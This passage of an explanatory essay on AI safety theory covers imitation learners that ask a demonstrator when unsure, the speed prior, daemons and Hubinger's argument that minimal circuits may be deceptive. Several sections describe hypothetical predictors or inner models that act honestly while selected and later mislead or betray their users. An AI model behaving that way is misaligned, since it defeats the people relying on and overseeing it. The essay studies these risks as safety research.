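- Take the probability of asking at each step, cube it and add up the results over all time. The expected total is at most |A| α^(−3) (24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of possible actions. Since the total is finite, the imitator asks less and less often, though it may never stop completely.
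- As long as the true model stays among the kept ones, events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge are also unlikely with the imitator in charge. This assumes that an action has the same effects whoever chooses it. The second probability may shrink much more slowly than the first, so a one-in-a-billion disaster could become considerably more likely.

The designers must set α well below w, so the bound on asking is roughly proportional to 1/w^4. Each extra bit in the length of the true model halves w and multiplies the bound by 16.

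In practice the imitator may do much better than this. In a small test, it stood in for a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with about half a million models to consider. Over 32,768 steps it queried the agent about 487 times on average, and no client left. The theorem's bound for this test is about 2 × 10^50 if all the models start with equal weight. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suspect that better bounds may exist. The main weaknesses they see are that the true model must be among the hypotheses and that the designers must estimate its weight to choose α, for which the paper has no general method.

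### How many questions are enough?

Cohen presented the result to other safety researchers in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Christiano replied with a case in which any safe method has to ask many questions. There are N decisions and N equally likely hypotheses, one of which is true. At one decision, all the false hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action, and only the true one disagrees. At each of the others, a single false hypothesis disagrees and the rest are right. The decisions all look alike, with one hypothesis against the rest, so the only safe policy is to ask each time. That takes about N questions, or 1/w. Christiano thought w was probably less than 2^(−10^14) for a model of a person, which would make the number of questions impractically large.

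Cohen accepted the example but thought it unrealistic. Most wrong models of a person make mistakes about ordinary things, so at first each question might eliminate half of them. Eventually only the true model and the malicious models that predict equally well would remain. The number of further questions would then depend on the ratio between their weights, not on w alone.

Kosoy sketched an algorithm that makes this precise for predicting single bits with deterministic hypotheses. Suppose the malicious hypotheses have a combined prior weight of at most m, and the true one has a weight of at least t. The system first discards every hypothesis that weighs less than t. It then predicts a bit if all the remaining hypotheses agree on it, or if the weight in favour of it exceeds the weight against it by more than m. In the second case, the malicious hypotheses weigh too little to have changed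 the result. If neither condition holds, the system asks for the correct bit.

While the total remaining weight is well above m, each question removes about half of it. After that, each question removes at least one hypothesis, and only about m/t of them can be left. The number of questions is therefore around log(1/m) + m/t. If m is 1/100 and t is 1/10,000, this is about 7 + 100. Christiano agreed that the sketch was enough for people who behave deterministically, and expected the number of questions to grow with the square of m/t for people who don't.

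Christiano also saw a significant chance that m/t is 2^100 or more, which would make any such method hopeless. A model of a person might be a trillion bits long, and he wouldn't be surprised if a malicious model were 100 bits shorter. Cohen guessed that it would be longer, because a malicious model must work out the truth and also decide when to lie. Christiano answered that writing down part of a program's work can take more bits than writing down the whole program. A short program might first work out a detailed description of the person and then run it. Kosoy had argued that such a large ratio would mean we probably live in a simulation, but withdrew this and agreed that malicious hypotheses might have a large advantage.

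So asking questions protects people only if something else keeps m/t small. One way is to design a better prior, with importance weighting and the anthropic update built in. Christiano found this approach frightening because an attacker could exploit anything the designers got wrong, including their choice of programming language. Kosoy was more hopeful because attackers who evolve in the kind of universe that a flawed prior favours would tend to share its flaws, and so would often aim at the wrong targets. Christiano preferred to build a system that can notice whatever the attackers notice, such as that certain decisions matter more than others.

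Cohen still considers imitation a promising route. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) dispute six arguments that imitation is dangerous, including Christiano's from 2016. They are more worried about systems that pursue a reward and use an imitator only as a restraint. With two co-authors, they showed in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that requiring such a system, if advanced, to stay close to a Bayesian imitation of a trusted person does not reliably control it. They suggest a stricter principle, "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

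### Taylor's assessment in June 2017

About three months after the post on benign induction, Taylor explained in a personal statement why work on MIRI's machine learning agenda had made little progress. Taylor's most concrete work had been on ambiguity identification, the problem of getting a system to notice when its data do not settle a question. KWIK learning is one approach to it. In retrospect, this line of work seemed to Taylor like a dead end, though Taylor was not highly confident of that. The 2021 theorems suggest there was more to find, although they assume that the true model has a weight the designers can estimate.

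Taylor had also come to think that benign induction was philosophically as well as mathematically hard. Current thinking about it was confused, so an attempt to formalize that thinking would fail. Taylor had spent a long time on this and similar problems, and still found it hard to imagine the premises or conclusions of a convincing proof.

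## Penalizing computation

A naturalized inductor and an importance-weighted one both have to reason correctly about aliens, which is difficult. Taylor's third repair starts from the intuition that predicting humans well shouldn't require thinking about aliens. Ideally, the inductor would just model the person in the sealed room. A zoo Earth comes with a large surrounding world, which takes a lot of computation to simulate. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor therefore asks whether penalizing hypotheses for the computation they use would help, an idea Christiano had also discussed.

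The universal prior ignores running time. If two programs have the same length, they get the same weight, even if one takes a second and the other takes longer than the age of the universe. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an alternative, the speed prior, in 2002. In the simple version used here, a program p that runs for t(p) steps has a weight of

2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p).

Doubling a program's running time halves its weight, just as adding one bit to its length does. The program's total penalty in bits is therefore its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time.

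Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, gave the first proof that a prior of this kind predicts well. Their variant can predict data from any source whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length. Unlike the universal prior, this prior can be computed, but the time needed may be doubly exponential. If it grew as 2^(2^n) for n bits of data, 10 bits would take 2^1,024 steps, far more than any real computer could perform.

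### A short program that reasons

Taylor does not expect the speed prior to solve the problem, because a program can reason abstractly about the probability that Earth is in a zoo, without simulating zoo Earths. Taylor sketches one such program that could be both short and fast. It contains some laws of physics and an algorithm similar to a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved.

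Suppose three programs fit the data equally well. The first is a local model of the person. The second simulates a whole universe. The third is an abstract reasoner that contains a description of the universe (say, 2,000 bits) and instructions for reasoning about it (say, 1,000 bits).

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Cost if each doubling of time costs one bit | Cost if every 2^45 steps cost one bit |
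|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model | 10,000 | 2^50 | 10,050 | 10,032 |
| Universe simulation | 2,000 | 2^20,000 | 22,000 | about 2^19,955 |
| Abstract reasoner | 3,000 | 2^80 | 3,080 | about 34 billion |

The speed prior eliminates the universe simulation. But the abstract reasoner's total penalty is 6,970 bits smaller than the local model's, so it has 2^6,970 times the weight and determines the prediction. On a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second, the abstract reasoner's 2^80 steps would take two weeks, while the local model would take about a millisecond. The speed prior adds only 30 bits to the abstract reasoner's penalty for this difference.

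A penalty proportional to running time changes the result. If the penalty is one bit for every 2^45 steps, the local model's penalty is 32 bits and the reasoner's is about 34 billion bits.

Taylor was unsure how abstract reasoners would fit into a naturalized inductor, but thought it would be "pretty weird" if combining the speed prior with naturalized induction solved the problem.

### Would the reasoner's predictions be malign?

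The example shows which program controls the prediction, but not whether its predictions are malign. The reasoner might predict the person well, but it could go wrong in two ways. It might honestly conclude that most people in this situation live on zoo Earths, and so predict the aliens' message. Or it might be an agent with its own goals, which predicts accurately until a false prediction would serve those goals.

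A commenter on Taylor's post questioned whether the reasoner could predict what the aliens would make the person say without simulating the aliens. The commenter also couldn't see why a zoo Earth would get more weight than an Earth that nobody interferes with, except through the combined weight of a great many possible zoos.

The reasoner doesn't need a perfect simulation, but a vague idea of the aliens may not be enough. Suppose it gives a 99% probability to being on a zoo Earth but can only narrow the aliens' message down to 1,000 equally likely candidates. Each candidate gets about 0.1%. If the reasoner can work out exactly what an undisturbed person would say, that message gets the remaining 1% and is the most likely one. The aliens could control the prediction only if their message were easy to guess.

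A reasoner with its own goals doesn't need to guess what anyone else wants. In a 2019 exchange with Cohen about the speed prior, Christiano explained why such an agent might win. Scientists who know the laws of physics can work out fast approximations, but these are complicated because they contain many special rules and shortcuts. A program that contains only the physics and a general ability to do science can work out the shortcuts for itself, so it is much shorter than a program that lists them all. In the example above, this is how 3,000 bits can replace 10,000.

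Cohen replied that a program that does science should be shorter than one that does science and later betrays its users. Christiano asked what general method of discovery would be at least as short and fast as an agent that uses discovery for its own ends. Cohen had no complete algorithm, but pointed out that many of the powerful algorithms people have found are short.

Some of these algorithms show that clever reasoning doesn't require an agent. Consider a system of linear equations with 1,000 unknowns, each either 0 or 1. Trying all 2^1,000 combinations would incur a penalty of 1,000 bits under the speed prior, the same as writing the answer into the program, so blind search gains nothing. But Gaussian elimination, the method students learn for solving such systems, needs only about a billion steps, a penalty of 30 bits, and its instructions are equally short for any number of unknowns.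 It has no goals beyond solving the equations. Christiano and Cohen disagreed about whether anything similar exists for doing science in general.

### Heavier charges

Christiano thought the only good arguments for safety applied when the prior penalizes running time and not complexity, since this rules out all such reasoning. The penalty must be larger for a world whose physics is harder to compute.

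In the example, the local model scores better than the reasoner when the penalty is one bit per 2^67 steps, but worse when it is one bit per 2^68. Too heavy a penalty causes another problem. If the sensor's record is a billion bits long and the penalty is one bit per 1,000 steps, the local model's total is about a trillion bits. A program that merely lists the record has a total of about a billion, so it scores better than the local model even though it contains no information about what comes next.

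Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, discusses this difficulty in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022). He imagines a system that learns to predict balls bouncing in a box. If the balls collide only with their neighbours during training, the fastest program checks only for those collisions, and its predictions fail once the balls mix. A simplicity prior would favour one general rule for any two balls. More varied training data would reduce the problem, but designers must still balance speed against simplicity. Hubinger thinks favouring speed probably makes a system safer, though possibly less capable, but he doubts it would be enough by itself.

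There may be no single penalty on running time that suits every world. Sterkenburg describes a standard view among Bayesian philosophers that evidence supports a prediction only relative to prior assumptions. The penalty is one such assumption, and the designers have to choose it before they can trust the inductor.

### Networks without weight sharing

Taylor also reports Christiano's suggestion that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. A neural network calculates its output by multiplying and adding numbers, many of which are parameters, or weights, adjusted during training. Weight sharing means using the same parameter in many places.

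A convolutional network, designed for images, might use nine parameters to look for an edge in a 3-by-3 patch of pixels, and apply the same nine at a million places in the image. Without this weight sharing, it would need nine million parameters, and training would have to set each one correctly. Taylor compares the lack of weight sharing to a severe penalty on computation, since every additional step needs its own parameter. Such a network would need roughly 2^80 parameters to carry out the reasoner's 2^80 steps, about a billion times as many as for the local model's 2^50.

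Weight sharing removes this protection. Taylor notes that sufficiently large convolutional networks have the same problem as Solomonoff's inductor, because they can simulate worlds such as the Game of Life. In that game, the same rule determines every cell's next state from the 3-by-3 block centered on it. A convolutional network can therefore calculate one generation with about two dozen parameters, however large the grid. Even with separate parameters for each generation, a thousand generations need only about a thousand times as many.

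Taylor suggested studying whether Christiano's argument could extend to some networks with weight sharing. This matters because, as Christiano pointed out in 2018, almost all practical learning methods share weights or favour simplicity in some other way. A network that cannot share weights must learn to recognize an edge separately at every position in an image.

### Taylor's posts on daemons

Taylor had already written two posts in February 2017 about daemons, agents with their own goals that arise inside a search for good predictors or problem-solvers. If the most efficient way to solve a problem involves a daemon, penalizing computation won't remove it.

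In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, an agent wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets, or simulate an alien civilization and ask for a design. The aliens have a reason to supply one that works, but they might fill the rocket with robots that serve the aliens' values. Taylor found it strange that the agent could get a better rocket by thinking about aliens thinking about rockets than by thinking about rockets directly.

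In a toy model of how this could happen, a rocket design is a string of bits that works if its hash starts with 100 zeros. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the agent can only find a working design by trial and error, which would take about 2^100 attempts. The aliens know two working designs, one treacherous and one harmless, and they send the treacherous one. The agent can easily check that it works, and uses it because a treacherous rocket is better than one that fails.

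If the agent knew everything the aliens knew, it would ignore their message and choose the harmless design. Because the agent is running the simulation, it should in principle be able to learn whatever the aliens learn. Taylor concluded that an ideal agent might be able to avoid daemons. One commenter suspected that extracting the aliens' knowledge would conflict with running efficiently.

Taylor partly withdrew this conclusion in the second post. Even a maximally efficient agent would probably have daemons, and would spend some of its resources on an "immune system" against them. Taylor compared daemons to cancer in whales. A cancer can take over a whale, but the whale then can't gather food. Any animal that lived as whales do would also need defences against cancer, so cancer doesn't put whales at a particular disadvantage. Similarly, a daemon that takes over a system needs defences against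 daemons of its own.

A commenter worried that the defences could take a lot of resources if every part of a system had to guard against its own parts. If security adds 10% to resource use at each of ten levels, the total is multiplied by 1.1^10, or about 2.6.

### Can the smallest circuit contain a daemon?

In *Open question* (2018), Christiano isolated the question of efficiency by asking whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem, such as predicting a person's behaviour to a given accuracy, could be a daemon. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates without loops. Each gate operates once per input, so every additional step needs another gate, just as it needs another parameter in a neural network without weight sharing.

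He suspected that it could not. A daemon has to work out whether predicting well serves its goals, and a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and always predict well. Christiano also cited Taylor's idea that a daemon must contain a smaller circuit that does its useful work, and that one could in principle extract this circuit.

However, the useful work may be hard to separate from the rest. If cryptography scrambles the daemon's circuit, there may be no efficient way to turn it into a smaller circuit that still solves the problem. A proof would have to show that the smaller circuit exists without giving an efficient way to find it. The proof would also need a precise definition of a daemon, which Christiano did not have.

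Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the smallest circuit can be dangerous, because it may run its own search.

1. Take a large set of learning tasks, such as "classify this image using these training examples". A circuit could store the answer to each task, but then it would grow with every task. A circuit that learns from the examples stays about the same size, so with enough tasks it becomes the smaller option.
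2. The smallest circuit would use the fastest method of finding a model that does well. This would not necessarily find the fastest model. It would probably find a simple one, because simple models are easier to reach.
3. On at least one of the tasks, the model it finds is deceptive. It performs well during the search because this gets it selected, and later pursues something else.
4. Combine all the tasks into one. The smallest circuit for the combined task still runs the same search, so it sometimes produces the deceptive model.

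The penalty on computation applies to the outer circuit but not to the models the circuit searches through. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". In 2022 he added that a deceptive model with memory might need very little extra computation, since it could store the conclusion that it should behave well for now instead of working it out each time.

One commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would search at all. They argued that if minimizing the circuit removes unnecessary thoughts about deception, it should also replace the search with its result. Hubinger replied that this becomes impractical when there are many possible tasks. For example, an algorithm that keeps moving downhill is hard to beat at finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve. The commenter agreed that a stored list of answers would not work for such tasks, but still expected the best solution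 to be a collection of good rules of thumb.

Hubinger's formal proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, then the smallest circuit for some single task misbehaves too. Another commenter observed that the proof does not depend on how deception is defined or on whether the circuit searches. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general, and said he included the story about search to make its assumptions plausible. The case for dangerous minimal circuits therefore depends on that story, which neither side could test.

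Christiano found Hubinger's argument reasonably convincing, but still saw some hope for penalizing computation. If searching for small circuits is safe in itself, the danger comes from the less careful search inside the circuit. People who understood this could rate answers higher when they came from a careful inner search, and so train the system to take the same precaution. Christiano was unsure whether this could work at every level.

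### Time limits and a patient predictor

An inductor could also set a hard time limit. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* proposed giving equal weight to all programs of N bits that run for at most T steps. This still favours simple programs, because a program that needs only K of its N bits appears in 2^(N−K) versions, one for each setting of the unused bits. Together, these versions make up 2^(−K) of all N-bit programs.

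The commenter argued that this inductor has a guarantee like Solomonoff's, though only relative to programs within the limits. Lucius Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* (2025) proves a somewhat weaker bound for time-limited induction and derives a related one for neural networks.

A critic in the thread replied that a time limit will usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes too much computation. The inductor would then search a huge number of programs for anything that predicts well, and might find another inductor, with a different prior and perhaps its own goals. This second inductor would be similar to Taylor's abstract reasoner. The first commenter was content with any program that predicted well, and noted that scientists also rely on approximations. He also thought that the shortest way to run a program would almost never be to use an inductor that works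 out how to run it. The critic answered that a moderately complex world can take more bits to describe than many inductors do.

They then disagreed about whether the error bound excludes a predictor that waits before misleading anyone. The bound doesn't exclude such a predictor, and neither does Solomonoff's guarantee. If the honest program takes 10,000 bits, the bound allows about 1,000 disastrous errors that each add 10 bits of loss. It would exclude even one such error only if the honest program were shorter than 10 bits.

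The time limit can do more than the bound. In the earlier example, a limit of 2^60 steps would keep the local model and exclude the reasoner, however patient it was. But this works only if every dangerous program is slower than the honest one, and if the designers know roughly how long the honest one takes. Another commenter added that programs on a real computer can do more than print predictions, and might try to exploit the hardware they run on.
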